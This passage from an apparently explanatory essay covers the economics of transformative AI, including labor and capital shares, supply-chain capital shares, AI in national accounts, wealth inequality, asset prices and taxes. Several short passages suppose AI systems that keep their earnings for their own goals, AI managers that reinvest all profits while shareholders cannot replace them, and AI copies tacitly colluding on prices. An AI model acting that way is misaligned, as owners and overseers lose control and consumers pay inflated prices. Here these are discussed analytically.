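Patel objects that only humans want human baristas. Money that people spend on each other's services stays among people, but they also buy machine-made goods, and that money flows into an economy of machines that build factories and do research. Little of it comes back, because machines have no preference for human work. Patel therefore expects the human part of the economy to keep shrinking as a share of the whole.

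Having many machines is not enough to prove this, as Patel concedes. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but he cites research by Jones that found the share of the economy spent on computing has declined. Trammell adds that GDP counts only final consumption and investment, so what machines sell to each other matters only if it ends up in one of these. The objection is therefore strongest for investment. If machines build all new machines and owners reinvest 80 percent of the economy's income, human services can earn at most the remaining 20 percent.

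Some owners may well reinvest that much. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, which spends its money on data centers. Trammell argues that people who never tire of accumulating capital save the most, so in the long run they would own most of the wealth and nearly all spending would follow their tastes. Imas replies that returns on investment would fall if most people had enough machine-made goods, and that past tycoons ended up building libraries. Patel and Trammell think this happened largely because tycoons died and left their fortunes to foundations or to heirs who squandered them, which longer lives or better-designed trusts could prevent. Imas says he has no answer if wealth is so concentrated that a few exceptional people are enough to sustain this reinvestment.

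### What data would decide it

Imas wants to know, task by task, how much more people will pay for a human. He suggests conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product with different features so that researchers can estimate what each feature is worth to them. Patients might choose between a fully automated appointment at $5 and one at $30 in which a doctor delivers the diagnosis. Varying the price would also show how quickly patients switch to the automated appointment as the doctor becomes more expensive. According to Imas, nobody has this data.

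Most of the existing evidence concerns art and writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rate the same painting, music or news headline lower when they believe AI made it. But higher ratings need not mean higher prices. In Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), 654 participants read part of a short story. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), readers who knew that AI had written the story found it less authentic and evocative. But they gave up as much of their pay from the study to read the ending as the other group did, although 40 percent of participants said they would pay less for AI work. This does not necessarily contradict the art-print result. Anyone can copy a text, so a story may be more like one of 500 prints than a single original.

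Evidence from actual markets is less favorable to human makers. One online image marketplace began accepting AI images in December 2022 and required sellers to label them. Samuel Goldberg and a coauthor studied 3.2 million of its images, and according to Stanford's business school, the AI images substituted for human-made ones. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found that illustrators on the site Pixiv cut their uploads most when they drew characters that AI users also favored. Still, someone who needs a picture for a brochure may not care who made it, so these results are weak evidence about nurses or teachers.

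Newer experiments are also about objects. Heinrich et al. (2026), in *Valuing AI Art*, registered a trial that auctions artworks and mugs with poems on them and varies whether bidders learn if a human or an AI made them. A similar trial with medical appointments or tutoring would test Imas's claim more directly.

Even good data of this kind would not test Trammell's argument because, as Patel points out, nobody can ask people what they would pay for goods that do not exist yet. A better test will be possible when some products need no human work anywhere in their supply chains. If people spend a shrinking share of their income on such products as they get cheaper, even as new ones appear, then Imas's mechanism is operating, and if the share keeps growing, Trammell's is.

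## Whether AIs are capital, workers, owners or consumers

Imas and Trammell disagree about how much people will spend on human services, but both count all machine earnings as income from capital. That seems natural for a tool like a tractor, which a farmer can buy and sell, but less so for a machine that, like a farmhand, could both quit and learn a job its employer hadn't planned for.

An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, has some features of each:

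| | Tractor | Farmhand | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone own one? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How fast can the number grow? | As fast as factories can build them | As fast as the population | As fast as factories can build chips, since copying the software costs almost nothing |
| Can it decide how to do a job? | No | Yes | Often |
| Can it learn a new task? | No | Yes | Often |
| Who receives its income? | The owner | The farmhand | The owner |

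The relevant rows depend on the question. For growth, AI resembles capital because its quantity can increase quickly, whereas the number of workers changes slowly and so limits growth. For which jobs a machine could take over, the relevant rows are those on deciding and learning, where AI is closer to a worker.

### Slavery and the labor share

In the American South before 1865, slaveholders bought, sold and mortgaged people and left them to heirs, as they did with land. But enslaved people also made decisions, learned trades and resisted. Economists who study such an economy have to choose whether to count them as capital, workers or both.

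Suppose a plantation sells $1,000 of cotton a year. Its land and tools contribute $200 of this and the work of enslaved people contributes $800. The slaveholder spends $300 on their food, clothing and shelter, and keeps the remaining $700.

| How an economist counts enslaved people | Income the plantation generates | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| As property | $700 | 0% |
| As workers, by what their work adds | $1,000 | 80% |
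| As workers, by what they receive | $1,000 | 30% |

In the top row, the enslaved workers' food is a cost of production, like hay for a mule, so it is not counted as income. The arithmetic is correct in every row. The top row matches the slaveholder's books, the middle row measures how much production depended on the workers, and the bottom row measures what they had to live on. The $500 difference between the middle and bottom rows is what the slaveholder took from them.

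A company that rents out an AI agent today fits the top row. It pays for electricity instead of food and keeps the rest of the income. The comparison with slavery is limited because enslaved people were plainly harmed, and nobody knows whether an AI system can be. But an economist who knew only that the plantation's workers were legally property would have concluded that labor contributed nothing to the cotton.

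### How much human work is left in a computer

A factory without workers can still depend on many people elsewhere. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly set of indicators, therefore includes a network-adjusted capital share. This is the fraction of each dollar spent on a good that ends up paying for what capital adds, anywhere in the supply chain. For each industry *i* it can be written as

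s_i = k_i + Σ_j a_ij · s_j

where k_i is the part of each dollar of sales that goes to the industry's own capital, and a_ij is the part it spends on inputs from industry *j*, which have a network-adjusted share of their own.

If a plant with no staff sells a laptop for $1,000 and spends $600 on parts, the remaining $400 is all capital income. The parts makers pay $300 to workers and $200 to their owners, and spend $100 on metal and power, whose producers split the money evenly between workers and owners. Capital receives $400 + $200 + $50, so the network-adjusted capital share is 65 percent, although the plant's own capital share is 100 percent. Trammell also counts the work that went into the plant's machines. If the plant spends $100 of its $400 on replacing worn-out machines, and half of that pays the people who build them, the share falls to 60 percent.

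Trammell's figure of about half for American computers and electronics is a share of this kind, and he told Patel that it has been very stable. People have to design the chips, write the software and keep the equipment running, so automating final assembly changes the total very little. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the electronics figure was flat or slightly falling, and that the highest figure for any sector was below its peak from earlier this century.

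By contrast, the economy's ordinary capital share has kept rising, which the lab classes as strong evidence of a transformation. Part of the rise may come from changes in accounting. Imas cites a paper by Atkinson which found that the labor share has not fallen if one applies the same accounting rules to every year. In one such change, US statisticians began in 1999 to count most software that companies bought as investment instead of a running cost. This raised measured GDP, and the increase was counted as capital income.

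The electronics figure could also be too low. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), official figures miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. The gap arises in the supply chain of other companies that do Nvidia's manufacturing. Most of Nvidia's income is profit rather than wages, so including it would probably raise the capital share.

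If the network-adjusted share of some machine reached 100 percent, machines could produce more machines of that kind without human labor. Today, a company that keeps adding equipment eventually runs short of people to use it. Without that limit, output would grow in proportion to capital. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year, owners reinvest 80 percent of it, and $10 of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by $24 − $10 = $14, or 14 percent a year, with no new workers or inventions. An invention that raised output to $40 would permanently lift growth to 22 percent. Trammell takes the steady growth of rich countries over the past centuries as evidence that they are not yet in such an economy, because each new technology would then have sped up their growth.

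A researcher interviewed by Forethought used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how fast a self-replicating economy could grow if labor were free. He estimated that it would double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Because the estimate assumes free labor, it can't be used to predict when labor might become free. Even if that happened, a shift in spending toward services provided by people could hold down the capital share of the whole economy.

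### AIs that spend money on their own goals

In all these calculations, people own the machines and decide how to spend the proceeds. An AI might instead keep what it earns. Courts would have to decide whether it could own property, governments how to tax it, and statisticians how to record its spending.

In national accounts, companies can invest but cannot consume. When a household buys electricity to play video games, that is consumption and adds to GDP. When a company buys electricity, the electricity is a cost of whatever the company sells, and GDP includes it only through the price of the final product.

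Consider an AI that earns $1,000 by designing kitchens for people. It spends $400 on electricity for that work and $300 on new chips. It spends the last $300 on electricity to work on mathematical problems that nobody pays it to solve. If everything is made in the same country, the accounts look like this:

| | AI counted as a company | AI counted as a person |
|---|---|---|
| People's consumption | $1,000 | $1,000 |
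| The AI's consumption | $0 | $300 |
| Investment in chips | $300 | $300 |
| GDP | $1,300 | $1,600 |

GDP is 23 percent higher in one column than in the other, although the physical activity is the same. The classification also matters if the AI buys a computer to run a copy of itself. This would be investment if the AI were treated as a company, but if it were treated as a person, the closest comparison is raising a child, which national accounts record as consumption.

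The income side has the same problem. If statisticians counted this AI as a person, it would have $600 left after paying for the electricity it needs for work. If they called that a wage, the labor share could be high in an economy where no human had a job. Patel raises the more extreme case of a von Neumann probe, a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the materials it finds. Trammell thinks the labor share, measured in the usual way, could be high in a world with such probes, presumably because GDP might never include much of what they do.

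Patel also argues that selection would shape what AIs want. AIs, or companies that run on them, that saved their income and grew would become more common, and a taste for human services would only slow them down. Imas sees no reason to expect that a fully autonomous AI would prefer to deal with people. If the owners in the earlier example reinvested everything, the economy would grow by 20 percent a year, doubling in less than four years, although nobody consumed anything. Economists normally value investment because it lets someone consume more later, which would never happen in this economy.

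Welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges whether outcomes are good for people, would also have to decide whether an AI's wishes count. One of its central results is that, under certain conditions, competitive markets lead to an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Suppose an AI outbids people for the last of the electricity. This is efficient if the AI's wishes count, because giving the power to people would leave the AI worse off. Otherwise it is wasteful, since moving the power would help people and harm no one whose wishes count.

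Economists usually infer what is good for someone from what she chooses. A woman who pays $5 for a coffee presumably gets at least $5 of benefit from it. This inference is much weaker for an AI, whose goals come from its training and which may have no experiences. Some people would still say that machines can benefit. Trammell notes that a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness in the world as possible, could have an almost unlimited use for wealth, such as running happy simulated minds on the energy of stars.

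### Counting agents and firms

The kitchen example assumes that we can tell where one AI ends and the next begins. But a company can run an AI accountant as a thousand copies during tax season and as ten in summer. If statisticians counted copies as workers, the company's AI workforce would shrink by 99 percent every year without anyone losing a job. If the company merged two copies that had learned different things, the count would fall from two to one with no knowledge lost.

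Economists can avoid some of the difficulty of counting AIs by measuring compute, as Restrepo does, since one copy running at ten times the speed can often replace ten copies. But compute alone does not determine output. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide up the work, coordinate and recombine the results.

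Measures of competition also rely on counting separate firms. Regulators often add up the squares of firms' market shares in percent. Ten equal firms score 1,000, and under US guidelines a market is highly concentrated if it scores more than 1,800. If all ten firms let copies of the same AI set their prices, the copies might arrive at the same high price without communicating. The market could then behave like one with a single seller, which would score 10,000.

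Even the boundary between one firm and another might become arbitrary. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained why companies exist when people could buy everything they need from each other. Buying on the market has costs, because buyers have to find suppliers, agree on terms and check the work, but managing employees has costs too. A company does a job in-house when that is cheaper.

Suppose a company needs a weekly sales report. Dealing with an outside supplier costs $40 in time and trouble, and managing the job internally costs $25, so an employee writes the report. AI agents might cut the supplier cost to $1, by comparing thousands of suppliers and checking their work in seconds, and the internal cost to $3. The company would then buy the report instead. But if agents also make fraud easier, dealing with strangers might remain expensive while copies of one AI coordinate inside a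 company at almost no cost, and companies would then grow.

If the costs of trading in the market and of coordinating work inside a firm both fell close to zero, Coase's theory would no longer predict the size of firms. One giant company and a million companies with one AI agent each could make the same goods equally cheaply. The boundary of a firm would still determine who owns what and who is liable when something goes wrong.

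### Sorting inputs by what they do

One response is to drop the division between capital and labor. The Polish economist Jakub Growiec proposed an alternative in *The Hardware–Software Model* and later developed it with two colleagues. As Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, put it, making anything takes physical action and instructions for that action. They call whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software:

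Y = F(X, S), with X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

One model of production divides inputs into hardware and software. Hardware consists of human physical labor and physical capital, including computers and robots. Software consists of human thinking and digital software, including AI. Hardware and software are complements, and production requires both, but people and machines can replace each other within each group. The standard model with capital and labor is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking.

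Suppose moving a parcel through a warehouse takes one unit of action and one unit of instructions. The machines can supply 1,000 units of action an hour, and 100 people each supply one unit of instructions an hour. The warehouse moves 100 parcels an hour because human instructions are the bottleneck. An AI that supplies another 900 units of instructions an hour raises this to 1,000 parcels. More copies of the AI would then add no output unless the warehouse also got more machines.

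Because copying software costs almost nothing, Growiec and colleagues expect the supply of software to grow in line with compute, and compute to drive long-run growth. Growiec's *The Hardware-Software Framework*, a summary for a general audience, predicts that AI able to do all essential thinking would speed up growth roughly tenfold, eventually to the growth rate of compute, and that labor's share of income would drop toward zero.

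The framework also weakens a common argument based on the Industrial Revolution, when machines took over physical work and people moved into jobs that required thinking. Growiec and colleagues call this false comfort, since we can't infer from it what happens when machines take over the thinking too.

Their data for the United States from 1968 to 2019 fit the framework but don't establish the prediction. Machines made up a growing share of hardware and digital software a growing share of software, as expected. But human capital, people's education and skills, contributed most to growth, with digital software second. The predicted acceleration therefore depends on a change that had not happened by 2019. The framework also assumes that energy and raw materials never become a bottleneck, which rules out the land shortage that worries Barnett. And it doesn't distinguish a rented AI from one that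 keeps its earnings, because both supply the same instructions.

Korinek has modeled people and AI agents in the same terms. Both supply services and use up scarce resources, such as food and housing for people and chips and power for AIs. In the extreme case, an economy of AI agents produces and uses large amounts of output without any human customers. This contradicts the popular idea that production would have to stop once people had no wages to spend. People could also end up worse off if the agents multiplied and used up resources that people need.

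### AI as ordinary capital

Many economists see no need for new categories for AI. Jones and Tonetti describe it as the latest form of automation, in line with the combine harvester and the software that replaced travel agents. In their model, capital and labor each have their own productivity at every task. A better computer makes capital more productive at the tasks that computers do, and an AI that writes code makes capital more productive at coding. This settles a long-running argument among economists over whether a better computer is like having two old ones or like giving its user more hours in the day.

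If AI is a continuation of automation, past automation is evidence about its effects. Jones and Tonetti calculate that US private-sector productivity would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023 if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950. This figure relies on estimates of past automation that they obtained from ChatGPT.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which Korinek wrote with Donghyun Suh, also treats AI as capital. In one example, there are ten units of capital for every unit of labor, and tasks are strong complements. At first, automation benefits workers almost exclusively. Later, capital income grows faster than output, and total wages fall. Once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, a unit of capital earns the same as a unit of labor, so workers receive one eleventh of income, or about 9 percent. From then on, the only difference between a worker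 and a machine is who receives the income. With equal amounts of capital and labor, each would receive half.

Trammell and Patel extend the idea to entrepreneurs, whom they expect to become capital that owners pass down to their heirs.

Counting AIs as capital works well when people own them and can spend their income. An AI may make complicated decisions without changing the accounts, just as a driverless taxi chooses its own route and still earns money for its owner. The approach becomes misleading when people own an AI in name only. If a company's AI managers reinvest every dollar of profit and its human shareholders have no practical way to replace them, statisticians would still record the profits as income from capital, exactly as they would if the shareholders could spend the money. To distinguish the two cases, they would need to know whether the shareholders could force the company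 to pay a dividend.

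## Shares and the distribution of income from capital

If courts enforce ownership and companies pay dividends, people who own enough shares can live well without a wage, but most people own few shares or none. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this will probably be true in the future, although they don't think it was in the past. They conclude that income inequality would then keep widening unless governments redistributed wealth.

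### Why accumulating capital used to limit itself

Trammell and Patel compare capital to oases in a desert. Suppose the owners together sell 100 barrels of water a day at $10 each. If one owner digs a new well, he earns more and the price falls slightly. If they all dig and sell a total of 200 barrels, the price might drop to $4, so their combined income falls from $1,000 a day to $800 and the gains go to everyone who buys water.

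Capital has needed workers to be productive, so extra capital per worker has added less and less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. When the rich all saved more, the return on capital fell and wages rose, which kept their share of income from growing indefinitely.

Besides the literature review described earlier, Trammell and Patel offer several kinds of evidence that machines do not easily replace people. The capital share has stayed roughly constant for centuries. That would be a coincidence if machines could easily replace people, but it is natural if production needs both, just as spending on left shoes keeps pace with spending on right shoes. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labor, though they would have had more reason to improve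 machines if machines were plentiful and could do the same work as people. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers.

Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the middle of the 20th century, when capital was unusually scarce relative to output. If capital and labor were complements, the capital share should have been high, but it dipped. Trammell and Patel point out that both governments regulated capital heavily at the time. They also cite Rognlie, who found that capital and its share did move in opposite directions once he excluded housing and accounted for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods. The recent rise in the capital share of US nonfarm businesses, to as much as 44 percent, fits their account of the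 past less well.

### Whether capital's share would reach 100 percent

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn high wages, but production would not depend on them. Extra robots would then never sit idle for lack of workers, and if all owners accumulated robots, their combined income would rise. In the production function from the first section, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, a hundredfold increase in capital raises capital's share of income from 40 to 87 percent, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it to more than 98 percent.

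Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agrees that the capital share could rise a great deal but doubts that capital would keep growing forever. People build machines only if the return covers the value the machines lose each year plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent. He thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware makes it obsolete. With 3 percent for waiting, the return must exceed 33 percent, however many machines already exist.

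The same production function shows how much depends on this hurdle. Suppose the initial capital stock is worth one year's output, so it earns 40 percent a year before depreciation. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls as capital grows, but never below 16 percent.

| Return that owners require, including depreciation | Where capital stops growing | Capital share there | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
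| 33% | 2 times its initial level | 48% | × 1.16 |
| 20% | 36 times its initial level | 80% | × 3 |
| 15% | never | approaches 100% | rise without limit |

Machines replace labor equally easily in all three rows, so easy substitution alone does not push the labor share to zero. The capital share also overstates what owners can spend, because part of it only covers the machines' depreciation. In the top row, depreciation accounts for 30 of the capital share's 33 percentage points. After subtracting it, owners receive about 8 percent of the remaining income and workers 92 percent.

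But the table holds technology fixed. An invention that doubled output from the same inputs would lift the lowest possible return from 16 to 32 percent, above a hurdle of 20 percent. The improvements that make last year's chips lose value also let the same savings buy more computing power each year. Capital could therefore keep growing in what it can do even if its market value did not. Albrecht's argument is stronger where machines run short of something technology cannot replace, such as land.

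Albrecht describes another way for the labor share to reach zero. If machines were perfect substitutes for people, he argues, work would become worthless whatever the amount of capital. Restrepo's model is a counterexample, because an hour of work there is still worth the compute it frees. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees little point in asking how easily capital replaces labor in a world where, by assumption, it already has. That objection is fair once capital has replaced labor, but Albrecht is mostly asking about the decades before then, when people still do some of the work.

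### Who would receive the income

In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 1, because each person's income would become proportional to their wealth.

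People hold very different assets, however. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little from automation, because it doesn't help make robots, chips or energy, and billionaires don't want it. Much of its value comes from the building, which slowly wears out, or from being close to other people, which matters less if nobody commutes to a job. The land is often a small part of the price. The median US house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Homeowners would still have somewhere to live, and a house by a famous beach might rise sharply in value, but most houses would not provide an income that grows with the economy.

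Company shares would probably pay much larger dividends after transformative AI, but a small minority of households owns most of them. In 2023, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of the publicly traded stock held by households, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. The Gini coefficient for stock ownership is above 0.9, since ownership within the top 1 percent is also very unequal.

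Suppose an economy has 100 households with an average income of $100,000, and all income comes from stock distributed in this way:

| Households | Income of each | Income of each if the economy is 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | $5,400,000 | $270,000,000 |
| Next 9 | $433,000 | $21,700,000 |
| Next 40 | $15,000 | $750,000 |
| Poorest 50 | $2,000 | $100,000 |

Each figure is an average for its group, and many households in the bottom row would get nothing however large the economy became. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock.

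### How small differences compound

If everyone then saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, faced the same taxes and suffered no shocks, inequality would stop growing. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at 0.95. The highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

Saving rates and returns differ between investors, though, and the differences compound. Suppose two investors each start with $10,000 and reinvest everything. One earns 25 percent a year and the other 20 percent. After 30 years, the first has about $8.1 million and the second about $2.4 million. The first then has 3.4 times as much as the second, and after 100 years she has 59 times as much and owns more than 98 percent of their combined wealth. Different saving rates have a similar effect. If both earn 20 percent but one reinvests 95 percent of the income and the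 other 80 percent, the one who reinvests more is about twice as rich after 30 years.

Before automation, saving by the rich would have lowered returns on capital and raised wages, giving people without capital a way to catch up. Once capital can do all the work, only spending, losses, taxes or gifts would stop the gap between them from growing.

Rich investors have often earned higher returns. Piketty showed that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which he attributed to better managers and access to more investments. Many fast-growing companies are also private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. Private firms held 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. The usual explanation is that companies' value increasingly lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. Large investors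 can pay experts to examine a startup, which someone with $5,000 cannot afford to do.

Trammell and Patel expect this trend to continue, partly because companies go public to reach more investors. If a few people owned nearly everything, a company would gain little by listing its shares. But Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI could also make startups easier to value or help small savers pool their money. Savers can also invest in private firms indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do through its stake in OpenAI. The gap in the 25 percent against 20 percent example might therefore shrink, and the argument is much weaker if AI gives a schoolteacher the same investment advice and choices as a billionaire.

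Startups also redistribute wealth today by making new people rich. Suppose a founder with no savings builds a company worth $1 billion, and she and her first employees keep 30 percent of it. $300 million goes to people who weren't rich before, and the investors get the other $700 million. If the investors own an AI that does the founder's job, they get the whole billion. Large new fortunes would then go almost entirely to people who were already rich.

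Trammell and Patel also expect more rich families to set up trusts that pay descendants an income but don't let them sell the assets, because a family that spent its capital could not earn it back through work. Charitable foundations might grow enormously. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow their growth if they earned 25 percent a year.

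The distribution of wealth depends on how people invest as well as how much they save. Suppose an investor can make a bet each year with a 60 percent chance of doubling her stake and a 40 percent chance of losing it. If she bets everything each year, she has only a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after ten years. If she bets too little, her wealth grows more slowly than it could. The Kelly rule, which maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of wealth, says she should bet 20 percent. Trammell and Patel report that if people have the same saving rates and investment opportunities, those who invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything after a long enough time.

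Inequality between countries could stop shrinking for similar reasons. Over the past 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers more productive. If machines can run without workers, a country's income will depend mostly on how much capital it starts with. Oil or minerals might help, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners may own much of a country's resources, as they do in South Africa, where their share is about half.

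### Whether inequality would matter amid plenty

An economy that produced so much might satisfy everyone's material wants. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asks whether it would matter that someone owns no robots if she can have any food, clothing or service she likes. Zvi says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging, even if other people owned galaxies. He also cites a review in *Nature* that concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being.

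Their argument assumes that everyone gets some of the output. In the table of 100 households, fiftyfold growth gives the poorer half an average of $100,000 each, but a household without shares still gets nothing. Zvi accepts that people without capital would need government transfers or private charity to survive. He thinks this would be cheap, since with average household income at $5 million, 1 percent of all income would provide $50,000 for every household.

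Patel thinks extreme inequality would be wrong even if everyone were rich. As Zvi recounts it, Patel would object to Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies while everyone else had a real income of $10 million a year. Thompson suspects that people will still feel poor, because they judge their lives by comparison. His first flight, at age ten, gave him status in his small Wisconsin town, whereas people now compare themselves with strangers on private jets. Relative wealth also affects what people can buy. However many robots there are, only one family can own a particular beach, probably the richest bidder.

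Zvi worries more about the political danger than the unfairness, since rich people can turn wealth into control over governments. This weakens his point about cheap transfers. Someone who owns nothing could live very well on $50,000 a year from the state, but only as long as the people who control the state want to keep paying it. Trammell and Patel want capital to be widely owned for this reason, so they favor a progressive tax on capital over cash payments alone.

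### Why share prices could fall while dividends rise

Someone who owns shares might expect their price to soar along with dividends. Early buyers of shares in AI companies have done very well, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why faster growth could lower the price of shares in general. The price is the value today of all future dividends. If dividends grow steadily at a rate g and investors require a return of r, then

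price = next year's dividend / (r − g)

If investors require a return of 7 percent, a share with a dividend of 100 that grows 2 percent a year is worth 100/(0.07 − 0.02) = 2,000. Suppose AI doubles the dividend to 200 and raises its growth to 15 percent, but the required return rises to 30 percent. The price falls to 200/(0.30 − 0.15), or about 1,333. An owner who keeps the share immediately receives twice the income, which then doubles about every five years, while an owner who has to sell gets a third less than before.

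The required return could rise because people who expect to be much richer in ten years want to save less and borrow more now, which lets lenders charge more. In the simplest models, the interest rate is the sum of two terms: people's rate of impatience, and the growth rate divided by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. If the elasticity is below 1, each extra point of growth raises the interest rate by more than a point, so the gap between r and g widens and a share paying a given dividend is worth less. The numbers in the example imply an elasticity of about 0.57.

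Economists disagree about this elasticity. A study of mortgage borrowers cited by Chow and colleagues puts it at 0.1, which would mean a steep fall in prices. Research on asset prices usually assumes a value above 1, which would mean a rise. (Chow and colleagues reverse this rule in one sentence, but state it correctly when discussing the 0.1 estimate.) Their comparison of many countries also suggests a value above 1. On average, real (after-inflation) interest rates rose by about half a point for each one-point rise in expected growth. If that relationship held for shares too, a rise in growth from 2 to 5 percent would lift the required return from 7 to about 8.6 percent, and a share paying a dividend of 100 would be worth about 2,800 instead of 2,000. Chow and colleagues warn against relying on any single estimate, and growth of 15 percent is far outside their data.

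Risk can push share prices down even if interest rates do not rise. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a blog post with the abstract of a new paper, describes a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares, rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. If dividends grew as fast as the economy, r − g would be at least 9 percent, and investors would pay about $11 or less for each dollar of next year's dividend, compared with $20 in the earlier example.

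Share prices could therefore be a poor guide to how well owners will do. For someone buying shares as insurance against losing her job, dividend income matters most, unless she has to sell during the transition.

### What markets seem to expect

Because real interest rates tend to rise with expected growth, they also indicate what investors expect. In a 2023 essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that rates would be high if investors expected explosive growth, or if they expected AI to kill everyone, which would make savings useless. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. At the end of 2022, the ten-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent, which in their data corresponded to growth of about 2.6 percent a year.

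Newer evidence shows that bond markets do react to AI, but in the opposite direction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined yields on US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. They began before the releases, possibly because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

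Many other things move bond yields, and 30 events is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compared the changes with those around other dates, such as Federal Reserve meetings, and dropped up to three releases at a time to check whether a few drove the result. The declines around good news for AI remained large, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but what the declines mean is much less clear.

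In the simplest model, a fall in yields means investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. The average release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. If every cut had lasted, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points, most of the growth that people normally expect. Investors are unlikely to have become this pessimistic because AI improved.

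Interest rates could also be low even if investors expect faster growth. AI gains may go mostly to people who already own shares, so investors who hold safe bonds expect to consume less and save more. Rich winners may put much of their new wealth into safe assets. Faster growth could also improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell these explanations apart. Low interest rates are therefore much weaker evidence against transformative AI than they seemed in 2023.

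Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* that the company that builds transformative AI might be private and that a government might seize its profits. A reader replies in a comment that chip makers are mostly public and hard to displace, so their prices relative to other shares could still be informative. Comparing shares in this way avoids the problem that interest rates affect all of them, but a high price for a chip maker could also reflect an ordinary boom in demand for chips.

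Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, look instead at what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. To at least break even, these companies need AI to make their sector about 2.7 times more productive. This alone would add 5 percentage points to total US growth by 2030, and further breakthroughs could raise this to 58 points. Wachter and Wachter infer from the stock market's valuation that the chance of another such boom is about 4 percent a year after 2030.

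These figures depend on the companies' managers being right on average. Telephone companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when their investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP, and many went bankrupt after laying far more cable than customers needed. The five technology companies plan to spend 2.4 percent of GDP in 2026.

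## Taxes when little income comes from work

Most households own too few shares to live on dividends, so if wages collapsed, they would depend on money that governments collect and pay out. Governments now collect most of that money from work. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts labor's contribution at about three quarters of US federal tax revenue. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions each provide roughly a quarter of revenue, according to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, a column from ITIF, a US technology policy think tank. Payroll taxes fund nearly all of Social Security, the US public pension. Its old-age fund is projected to run out in 2032, according to Legal 500's *Why AI Demands A New Tax Conversation* (2026).

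Most rich countries also tax consumption, usually through a value-added tax (VAT), which firms collect at each step of production and consumers end up paying. The United States has no federal VAT, only state and local sales taxes.

### Why theory favors taxing wages and spending

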